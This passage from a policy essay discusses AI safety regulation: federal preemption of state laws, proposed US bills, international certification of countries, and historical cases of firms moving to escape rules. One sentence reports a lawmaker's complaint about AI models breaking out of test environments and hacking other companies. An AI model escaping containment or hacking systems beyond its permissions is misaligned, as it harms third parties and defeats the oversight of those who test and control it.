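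Bullock worries even more about laws that do not exist yet. The present state laws were meant as a foundation, and he expects states to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. The present laws' sponsors evidently want to go further too. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Wiener, Bores and Didech have asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up. Bullock fears that the draft would have locked in a 2026 framework indefinitely. "Indefinitely" seems too strong, because states would regain their power after three years unless Congress voted to extend the ban, though three years is a long time in AI.

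The federal half of the bargain also had weaknesses. The government could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but the draft did not clearly require the developer to fix what the auditor found. It protected whistleblowers who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger from legal work. States could not have filled either gap with a new law on AI development while the ban lasted.

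Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws on transparency, incident reports and audits with federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act moved in that direction, which helps explain why he praised it so soon after criticising its predecessor. He also warns opponents of preemption that doing nothing has drawbacks. On 12 June the federal government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He sees this as a licensing system that officials improvised under laws written for other purposes, with no due process for the company.

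Even replacing each state duty with a matching federal one can leave a temporary gap if the state duties end before the federal ones work. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government should at first provide independent checks itself, because a private market for them doesn't exist yet and will take time to develop. The group wants any preemption to be narrow and conditional. It also complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

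### Two proposals for a federal floor

On 19 November 2026, about two weeks after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, two groups of House members put forward plans that would keep stricter state laws.

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said in a news release that the full text would follow. Unlike the July bill, the revision would let stricter state rules stand. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, for example, New York could require a report within 24 hours under the revision but not under the July bill. Trahan had accepted preemption in a compromise with Obernolte, but she probably had less reason to offer it with a Democratic majority coming.

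The other plan is an outline for a SAFE AI Act by Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah). The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. The act would also give the government a targeted emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

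The sponsors are still collecting advice on the text, and its wording will affect how it applies to internal use. Maloy spoke of companies showing they had done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". Jacobs complained about models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. A duty that began only at wide use would come too late for the incidents Jacobs described.

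A federal floor lets states write rules for dangers that the federal rule leaves out, which shared enforcement alone does not. Trahan's June draft already let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) compares this arrangement to the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. A state could pursue a violation that the Commerce Department neglected, but if the federal rule left out a danger, there would be no violation to pursue. States have no duty to fill such gaps under a floor, however, and some legislatures may lose interest once they believe that the federal government is in charge.

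### The patchwork objection

Opponents of a floor reply that companies would have to follow the federal rules and still watch every state legislature, and that the strictest state could in effect set the rules for the whole country. A national standard was supposed to solve this problem. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill for offering uniform standards in place of fifty sets of state rules.

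Defenders of state law answer that the patchwork of state laws has so far been very consistent. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bullock describes their transparency provisions as "substantially identical". California's law also allows a state office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own rule.

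This is a good answer to complaints about the present cost, but it fits poorly with the rest of the case for several regulators. Three nearly identical laws that rely on the same company documents provide little independent detection. If states use their freedom to pass stronger and more varied laws, as Bullock expects, detection will become somewhat more independent, but compliance costs will rise. So far, the states have achieved some useful variety by building on one another's work. Illinois kept the common core and added audits, an idea the federal sponsors then took up.

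How much a federal floor burdens developers will depend on the kind of rules states add to it, since developers can meet extra reporting and audit requirements far more easily than conflicting training rules. Congress could set a floor for reports, audits and safety plans and still override state rules that make it impossible to comply with another state's law.

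## The case for rules that cross borders

Congress can set minimum or maximum standards for state laws, but not for the laws of other countries. Supporters of international rules think this limit matters more than how any country divides power at home. If a developer can do dangerous work in a country that does not regulate it, other countries remain exposed however good their own laws are. Only governments acting together could fully close this territorial gap.

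*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes this case in detail. Harms that cross state lines can also cross national borders, and so can models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many more groups could use a stolen or freely published model than could build it. Governments may also weaken their rules to help their own companies. A national law cannot keep countries from undercutting each other on safety the way it can with companies inside one country.

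Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, expects some developers to move. In the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, he compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. But a company may not need to move its headquarters or engineers. The Berkman Klein Center's *silicon valley effect* (2025) summarises the work of the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun, who warns that the major AI companies experiment on vulnerable people in countries with permissive rules.

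### Arbitrage as a game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose to comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad, and a company that finds this too costly can leave the market. The possible outcomes are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion, or withdrawal, as when Google left China over censorship.

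If a developer withdrew a biased hiring tool from a country, that would protect the country's residents from it. Withdrawing a model that could help someone make a pathogen would protect them much less, because the developer could go on training and selling it elsewhere.

When many countries set AI rules at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results. Countries may each keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion, which works if compliance is cheap. They may harmonise their rules through treaties or mutual recognition. One large market may in effect set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when its charger rules led Apple to adopt USB-C worldwide. Or countries may insist on such different rules that companies must build separate products for each market or leave some markets.

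*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If a government tolerates differences between countries' rules, companies can exploit them, but trying to stop this may split the market, so that developers lose the savings of building one model for everyone. Groups of like-minded countries could avoid both problems by agreeing on common rules, but rivalry over AI pushes governments towards isolation.

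Lancieri and colleagues predict "strategic fragmentation", in which countries protect their independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data and cooperate only where it benefits them. They consider a single global regime unlikely in the short to medium term. They also warn that companies could harmonise rules themselves by persuading governments everywhere to adopt weak ones. Uniform international rules could therefore be as light as the uniform federal rules that some American companies want.

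Their framework shows how arbitrage could work, but it doesn't measure how often companies move. They say President Trump's January 2025 order rescinding earlier AI safety measures could encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. This example reverses the usual fear, because the permissive country is already home to the best-known frontier developers.

The EU has tried to stop companies from avoiding its AI Act by moving abroad. The Act applies to foreign providers that serve the EU market and requires them to appoint a representative in the Union. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that there are still opportunities for regulatory arbitrage.

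### AI as an offshore business

In *Offshore*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) predicts that harmful AI services will spread across borders as shell companies did. Suppose a firm wants to sell election misinformation that its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda could license an algorithm from an Irish firm, buy training data from a country with weak privacy law and run the system in a rented Brazilian data centre. The profits would go to a shell company in Guernsey. Each government would see only one part of the business, which might be legal there, and no one would be held responsible for the whole.

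Nussbaum also points to shipping. Owners register many of the world's large ships in Panama and Liberia, under "flags of convenience", to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and labour. He argues that if owners can avoid rules on something as easy to track as a cargo ship, software will be even harder to control.

The comparison fits the misuse of existing models better than the training of new ones, because training requires a data centre, which can't be moved by setting up a shell company. Nussbaum himself noted that the most effective systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, though he expected smaller and cheaper models to spread.

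His remedies come from the fight against money laundering. Governments would set up investigative teams spanning several countries and make large technology companies help police the rules, as banks already do for financial crime. He admits that this may not work very well, since money laundering is still a major problem.

Shipping standards can still reach an owner who chooses Liberia's flag, because the ship has to dock somewhere. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Maritime Organization audits countries' compliance with its standards, and ports can detain or turn away ships registered in countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues want a similar system for AI.

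### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each country to supervise its own companies. It would work as follows:

1. A group of governments agrees on minimum safety standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could begin.
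2. Each government writes the standards into national law and gives a regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The organisation checks both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and certifies the countries that pass.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also ban exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.
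5. The organisation makes these trade bans a condition of certification.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements, which is that each government would rather leave the burden of punishing rule-breakers to the others. Under this system, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. But if a large market left the system, others might follow, and Trager and colleagues accept that the agreement could then weaken or collapse.

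In one version of the national rules, a developer would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That threshold is a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, and Trager and colleagues expected to adjust theirs as algorithms improved. Companies that train large models would need licences too, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

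These licences would avoid the trigger gap inside certified countries, because developers would have to submit information before training began. If a developer moved to an uncertified country and trained a model there, the import ban would stop it from selling the model to members, and would also block a car designed with the model's help. If the developer used the model only internally and sold nothing, the import ban would have no effect, and members could only try to deny it more chips.

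The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expected arms control to be slower and harder, and did not want it to delay civilian rules.

Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization rules allow trade restrictions that protect life or security, but a government may have to show that its ban works and that no reasonable alternative would restrict trade less. Trager and colleagues think bans based on agreed international standards would probably be allowed.

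### Does listing countries change what they do?

Civil aviation has the closest working model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees aviation and publishes the results. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the UN agency's standards. China and the EU have related policies.

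Trager and colleagues note that aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the agency, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation also made flying safer, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the agency. Rules are also easier to enforce on aircraft, which land at airports that governments control, than on AI models, which developers can send across borders as files.

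The evidence on finance is more direct. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The "grey list" covers countries that have promised to fix their problems, and the "blacklist" covers more serious cases. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the body's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012.

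Researchers disagree about why blacklisting by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) leads countries to change their laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing led international banks to move resources away from listed countries and significantly increased the number of states that criminalized terrorist financing. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) re-examined the evidence for this market pressure. Later work with fuller data found no statistically significant link between listing and bank flows, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. One likely reason is that banks consult many competing lists and buy detailed information about individual clients. Governments may have changed their laws because they believed a listing would hurt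 them, even if it usually did not.

Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, compared blacklisted countries with statistical stand-ins built from other countries and concluded that blacklisting had contributed to a significant fall in GDP per person in some cases. Even so, Nershi thinks politics did more than economics to make countries adopt and enforce the laws.

There is good evidence that listing gets laws passed, but weaker evidence that it does so by driving money away. Some governments also adopted the financial standards without making sure that banks followed them. An AI list backed by compulsory trade bans would be harsher than most financial listings, which leave banks to decide how to react. The task force has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. The disputed financial results therefore don't show that an AI ban would fail, but they suggest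 that a certifier should test enforcement as well as read statutes.

### Secrecy, great powers and poorer countries

Checking enforcement is difficult because the evidence includes trade secrets. International inspectors at a frontier developer could learn how it trains its models and pass the methods to a rival. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections of leading developers to their home governments. If a standard depended on secret knowledge, a government could recommend it without giving the full technical reasons, or brief a few trusted officials, as states already do with nuclear intelligence.

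That protects secrets but weakens verification, because the certifier would have to rely on a national regulator that might be protecting its country's most valuable company. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who remarked that a lift inspected only by the owner of the house would inspire less confidence. They use his remark to support letting the new organisation inspect companies for governments that ask. But governments with frontier developers are the least likely to ask, and an outside check would matter most there.

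Great powers could also refuse to join. The nuclear powers share an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries, but Trager and colleagues concede that leading states' interests diverge more in AI. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced countries, or starting with a group of allies. A small group could agree faster and share secrets more easily, but if the United States or China stayed out, an import ban would require members to give up products from some of the world's best developers. Restricting chips looks more practical for a small group because only a few places make them.

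Marwala also considers a single global regulator unlikely and would settle for mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's safety certificates if the certificates are based on shared technical standards. Developers would keep auditable records of how they trained and tested their models. Mutual recognition requires less agreement than a global regulator, but a developer could seek its certificate from the most lenient country.

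Poorer countries have reason to fear any certification scheme. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that the Financial Action Task Force has listed. When the British Virgin Islands joined the grey list, it was one of only three listed countries from the Global North, with Bulgaria and Monaco, while 12 were African. A similar scheme for AI could cut off countries with no dangerous AI industry just because they can't afford a regulator.

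Trager and colleagues answer that the organisation could monitor companies on behalf of such countries and help them build regulators. Poorer countries would also have seats on the board. Aviation shows that such help is possible, since experts from several countries went to Kyrgyzstan to help fix problems found in a 2016 audit. As for the charge that powerful states would use the list against their enemies, a Lawfare review of Morse's later book reports that at least eighteen official US allies have been on the financial grey list. This is decent evidence that the United States does not simply control that list, though it does not show that the burden is fair.

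### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

Britain has the most prominent current plan for an international agreement. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office set out the aims of a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and governments keep AI out of the hands of bad actors.

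These aims are written down, but there is no agreed treaty text. The announcement names no country that has accepted them and proposes no trade penalty for refusing. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". No reliable safety test exists yet, so an international standard can't require one.

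Britain also plans to seek this agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Trager and colleagues assumed the opposite order, with national regulators in place before an international body began to certify them.

The United States and China have put less in writing. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails earlier in the year but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that their governments held a first AI dialogue in September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. In China's written account of that month's Washington summit, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human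 control’*), but that account is not a joint commitment. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the two sides would also discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither government has explained how this agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

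If Bessent's account is right, the two governments first found common ground on military AI, which Trager and colleagues had expected to be harder than civilian AI. But neither government has explained the understanding, so an inspector would have nothing to verify. BigGo Finance also reported that Washington tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the summit. Under the certification scheme, a country could get better access to chips by regulating AI well. The American limits are aimed at a rival, and better Chinese safety rules would probably not lift them, so the limits give Beijing little reason to accept an outside audit.

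## Do risky activities move when rules differ?

The case for rules that cross borders assumes that dangerous work will go wherever the rules are loosest. But moving costs money. A company gains by moving an activity only if

C > M + S + pF

C is the compliance cost the company saves over the life of the activity, including the cost of delay. M is the cost of moving people and equipment, and S is the profit on sales it loses by leaving. The last term is the expected penalty, the probability p that the home authority punishes the company multiplied by the cost F of the punishment.

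Suppose a company wants to test delivery drones for three years. Its home state requires safety observers and outside inspections, which would cost $4 million a year, while a neighbouring state's rules would cost $1 million a year. Moving would save $9 million over the three years. The company would spend $5 million on a new test site and lose a local contract worth $2 million in profit. Its lawyers see a 10% chance of a $10 million fine, an expected penalty of $1 million. These costs total $8 million, so the company moves and expects to gain $1 million.

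If the tests lasted only two years, the saving would fall to $6 million and the company would stay. It would probably also stay if the home state allowed sales only of drones tested to its own standard, because the company would then have to pay for the strict tests anyway or give up its home market. But if the home state banned the tests and the project was worth $30 million, staying would cost the company that full amount, so it would accept a much more expensive move.

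The formula leaves out two possibilities. A new company has nothing to move, so strict rules can influence where an industry grows even if no existing company leaves. A company can also sometimes change its activity so that the rule no longer applies. Both happened in the early years of genetic engineering.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge

In 1973 biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium that would then copy it. Some worried that the altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. After a voluntary pause on the experiments that seemed most dangerous, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes P1 as close to ordinary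 laboratory practice and P4 as requiring the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory.

The guidelines bound only federally funded research. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* counts sixteen bills in Congress to regulate the field, none of which became law. Private companies could legally ignore the guidelines but generally followed them.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further. In July 1976 it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by activists who wanted a much wider ban. The council later extended the moratorium while a review board studied the risks.

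David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, predicted that many top researchers would leave the city because of the DNA ban. McGinn (1976) put this prediction to Harvard professors in December for *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*. The chairman of the biology department said he knew of nobody who would leave because of the ban. It had directly affected one Harvard researcher, Tom Maniatis, who had taken leave to work at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York.

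Maniatis was not looking for laxer safety rules. *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (Xconomy, 2015) describes security at Cold Spring Harbor as tighter than at his Harvard laboratory. He then moved to the California Institute of Technology in 1977, where his team had to build a special laboratory, change clothes on the way in and out, and sterilise everything that left the room. *Tom Maniatis*, a profile by his old department, Harvard MCB, says he left for California a month after reading that Cambridge had extended its moratorium. He later returned to Harvard.

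A city ban is among the easiest rules to escape, since researchers can move to a laboratory in the next town. The small number of departures is therefore decent evidence against Baltimore's prediction. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months and did not cover less hazardous gene splicing, so most biologists could work on something else and wait. A permanent ban might have driven out more of them.

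According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the review board heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. In February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to pass the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance set fines of $200 a day and applied the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever funded it, which closed the gap the federal guidelines had left for private work there. It also kept a ban on the most hazardous experiments, including any that needed P4 containment.

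### The race to make human insulin

In 1978 Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biologist, took his team to Porton Down, a British military research centre, for a month to try to make bacteria produce human insulin. The team had already succeeded with the rat gene, but the NIH guidelines required P4 containment for natural human genes. Cambridge had banned P4 work, and the few suitable laboratories elsewhere in the United States were very hard to get into. Biogen, a new biotechnology company that Gilbert advised, paid for the trip.

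By moving to Britain, Gilbert gained access to a suitable laboratory rather than looser containment. Some people at the time described the move as an escape from American regulation. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, told Harvard's students that the experiment was possible only in Britain because British regulations were less stringent. British rules may have been more flexible about who could do the work and where, but Gilbert's team worked under P4 containment, the highest level in the American system and far stricter than the conditions it had used for rat genes at home. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalls showering on the way in and out of the laboratory, with gas masks ready in case the room had to be sterilised.

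The experiment failed because rat DNA from earlier work had contaminated the team's glass plates, so the gene they isolated at Porton Down was the rat insulin gene they already had, as Gilbert explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*.

Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, went abroad for the same purpose. The drug company Eli Lilly arranged for him to work at its facility in France, where, according to Stern, the containment rules were slightly looser. His experiment also failed, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey. By moving, both teams risked ruining delicate samples and having too little time abroad to start again.

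Genentech, a small Californian company, won the race without leaving the state. Its scientists built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human tissue. The NIH guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so the team could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco with minimal precautions. On 24 August 1978 it produced human insulin in bacteria. Genentech had scientific and commercial reasons to prefer the synthetic method, so the guidelines may not have determined its choice, but they slowed its rivals considerably. A regulator that counted only the researchers who left would have missed that the most important way around its rules was to change methods.

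Biogen chose Geneva for its first major laboratory. Xconomy links that choice to fears that a patchwork of American rules would cripple the industry. The company was international from the start and may have had other reasons to choose Switzerland. It was also new, so it had no large American laboratory to move. Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated gene splicing before almost anywhere else, yet it became one of the world's leading biotechnology centres.

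### Martin Cline's trials abroad

Martin Cline, who chaired the haematology department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), went abroad to escape scrutiny. In May 1979 he asked the university's committee on human experiments for permission to try gene therapy on patients with inherited blood disorders. A separate committee oversaw gene splicing, and at first each committee deferred to the other. Cline then promised to cut the DNA into fragments before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the guidelines on gene splicing would not apply. Four outside experts judged the experiment premature.

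Cline went ahead before the university had decided. In July 1980 he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and, five days later, a 16-year-old girl in Naples. He used recombinant DNA after all and told neither patient. The day after he finished in Naples, UCLA's committee rejected his proposal.

Israel's Health Ministry did not know about the treatment until the *Los Angeles Times* reported it that October, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency, so the patients had little protection from the ministry. But American rules still applied to Cline. According to Cook-Deegan, the rules on human experiments covered researchers at any institution that had signed an agreement with the government, even when they worked abroad. The guidelines on gene splicing covered molecules made with federal money. Cline resigned as department chair and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators'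 report to new applications for federal funding and for related research.

Cline probably thought detection unlikely and so underestimated p in the formula. Rumours among blood specialists reached an NIH scientist within months, and the penalty was severe because Cline depended on federal grants. A doctor at a private foreign clinic who wanted neither a grant nor an American university post would have had much less to fear. The penalties could deter others, but they came too late to protect the two patients Cline had already treated.

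Rules tied to funding can also push an activity into the private sector within the same country. For most of the period from 1980 to the mid-1990s, the US government would not pay for research on in vitro fertilisation. Cook-Deegan found that the work continued at private centres funded by patients' fees and donations, and that the federal government had lost its main means of controlling or even monitoring it. Some of this was displacement, because federally funded laboratories might otherwise have done the work.

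### Uber leaves San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel of each car. California required a permit for testing autonomous vehicles. The permit cost only $150, but holders had to report every crash and every time a human driver took over from the software. Uber argued that it needed no permit because its cars required constant human supervision. The state disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day, Uber sent its cars by truck to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, publicly welcomed them.

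Every term in the formula favoured a move. The cars were easy to transport. Uber lost almost no income by ending a small pilot programme, and its ordinary ride-hailing business in California continued. Arizona had no reason to punish the company for leaving California. The compliance cost Uber avoided seems to have been modest, since it obtained a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing there while keeping its programme in Arizona. Even a permit dispute can be enough to trigger a move when moving is this easy.

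On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes, reported in 2019 that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone, which the board judged to be the probable cause. The board also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its drivers.

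The board also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The state had no process for judging a company's safety precautions before the company tested on public roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them to, and it had no process for evaluating those it received. The board recommended that the agency require the assessments and evaluate them.

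The evidence doesn't show that Herzberg died because Uber moved. California also allowed companies to test with one employee behind the wheel, and its permit did not require the state to check whether the software could recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The permit system did give California more information and a quicker way to stop a company, so it might have exposed the weaknesses in Uber's programme before anyone died, but it might also have missed them.

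### Waymo stops everywhere

A dispute between California and Waymo in November 2026 turned out differently. On 11 November the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a closed freeway construction area and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide instead of moving the service to more permissive states, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its cars continued to run on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

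Waymo had much more to lose than Uber had in 2016. It was selling rides to the public, and it couldn't serve passengers in San Francisco by moving its cars to Phoenix. A serious freeway crash in another state during the dispute would also have damaged its case in California and its reputation everywhere. Its cars use largely the same software in every city, so a fault that sends them into a closed lane in California could do the same in Texas.

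That last reason makes the pause weaker evidence of California's influence, because a careful company might have stopped freeway rides nationwide after such incidents even if California had done nothing. Federal law also applied in every state, and by the end of November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). At the least, California's strict decision did not send more driverless cars onto freeways in other states.

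### Smokestacks near the state line

Individual cases get attention because something dramatic happened, so they are weak evidence of how often companies move. Statistical studies can compare thousands of decisions, including the uneventful ones.

Air pollution is a useful test because the wind carries some of the harm out of the state that allowed it. *How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem* (Monogan, Konisky and Woods, 2017) maps 16,211 major air polluters in the continental United States and compares them with 20,536 producers of hazardous waste, which also need roads, water and nearby towns but whose waste does not blow away. If the air polluters were more often near downwind borders than the waste producers were, the wind would be a likely reason.

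*Gone with the Wind* (American Journal of Political Science, 2016), which summarises the same research, reports that the odds of a site holding an air polluter rather than a waste producer were 22.4% lower at the farthest upwind point in a state than at its downwind border. If the two kinds of site were equally common at the border, air polluters would make up about 44% of the total at the upwind end. The effect was stronger for plants with highly toxic emissions and in states that relied heavily on incentives to attract industry. It was weaker in states with strong environmental programmes.

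Monogan and colleagues could not tell whether companies or state governments were mainly responsible. A company near the border faces less organised opposition, because many of the people who breathe its smoke vote in another state. A state government also has a reason to steer factories there, since it keeps the jobs and taxes while much of the harm falls on other states. The study measured where plants stood, not whether any had moved, so the 22.4% figure is not an estimate of relocation.

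Rivers complicate the comparison because power stations need water and rivers often form state borders. Morehouse and Rubin (2021), in *Do polluters use borders and wind to strategically locate?*, an early draft of their research, found that a quarter of coal-fired generating units were within five kilometres of a state border. To separate the effect of the wind from the need for water, they compared the area of the home state downwind of each plant with the area upwind. The need for water may explain why a plant is near a border, but not why its owner would prefer the side where the wind blows out of the state.

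Coal plants were disproportionately located where less of their own state or county lay downwind. Natural gas plants, which pollute less and face less regulatory pressure, showed no such pattern, which makes it harder to attribute the coal pattern to water or grid access. The final version of *Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin 2026) estimates that half of coal plants' emissions leave the state within six hours, and 99% leave the county. An earlier draft found that the Clean Air Act, which was partly meant to address pollution between states, had little effect on this downwind siting, though it seems to have led companies to put more coal plants in counties away from the state border.

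A power station is expensive to move once built, but its owner can choose among many sites beforehand. Rules and politics therefore have the most influence when the owner is choosing a site.

### Investment abroad after the Clean Air Act

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, studied whether stricter environmental rules led American multinationals to invest abroad. She used company-level data from 1966 to 1999, a period in which Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act. Under the act, regulators often require polluters in areas that fail the national air standards to install costly equipment that plants in cleaner areas can avoid. The changes therefore affected some companies much more than others, which let Hanna compare them while allowing for lasting differences between companies and for trends in their industries.

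She found that the amendments caused regulated multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3%. Many earlier studies had found little or no link between environmental rules and where multinationals invest. But the effect is too small for strict rules to have emptied the United States of polluting industry. An increase in foreign assets is also not necessarily relocation, because a company can build a plant in Mexico without closing one in Ohio.

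The study followed companies that already had the staff and experience to operate in several countries. A domestic manufacturer would first have had to learn foreign law, find suppliers and hire managers, so the 5.3% probably overstates how readily an average company would invest abroad.

### Coin offerings after the American crackdown

Coin offerings are far easier to move. In a coin offering, a company raises money by selling digital tokens to investors, often around the world. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded in a report that the tokens of one such venture, the DAO, were securities. Its reasoning threatened many other offerings that had ignored securities law. Europe had no comparable crackdown that year, and some European countries were trying to attract these offerings.

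Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted monthly offerings in eight world regions from January 2014 to December 2021. Europe's average rose from 2.6 a month before the SEC's report to 18.7 afterwards, an increase of 16.1. The average for each of the other regions rose from about 0.5 to 2.7, an increase of 2.2. Their main estimate is the difference between these increases, a gain for Europe of about 14 offerings a month relative to the rest of the world.

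That figure probably overstates the shift. Offerings boomed everywhere after mid-2017, and Europe already had far more of them than the average region, so the same percentage growth would have added more offerings there. Europe's monthly average grew about 7.2-fold, compared with 5.4-fold elsewhere. Had Europe grown only as fast as the other regions, it would have averaged about 14 offerings a month, four to five fewer than it did. One of the study's alternative models compares proportional growth and implies a similar effect of about 32%. Europe's share of all offerings rose from 43% to 50%.

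Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a few crypto-friendly places explained the result. When they excluded Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, the estimate fell from about 14 offerings a month to 5.7, so much of the gain was in those six places, though some of it was spread more widely.

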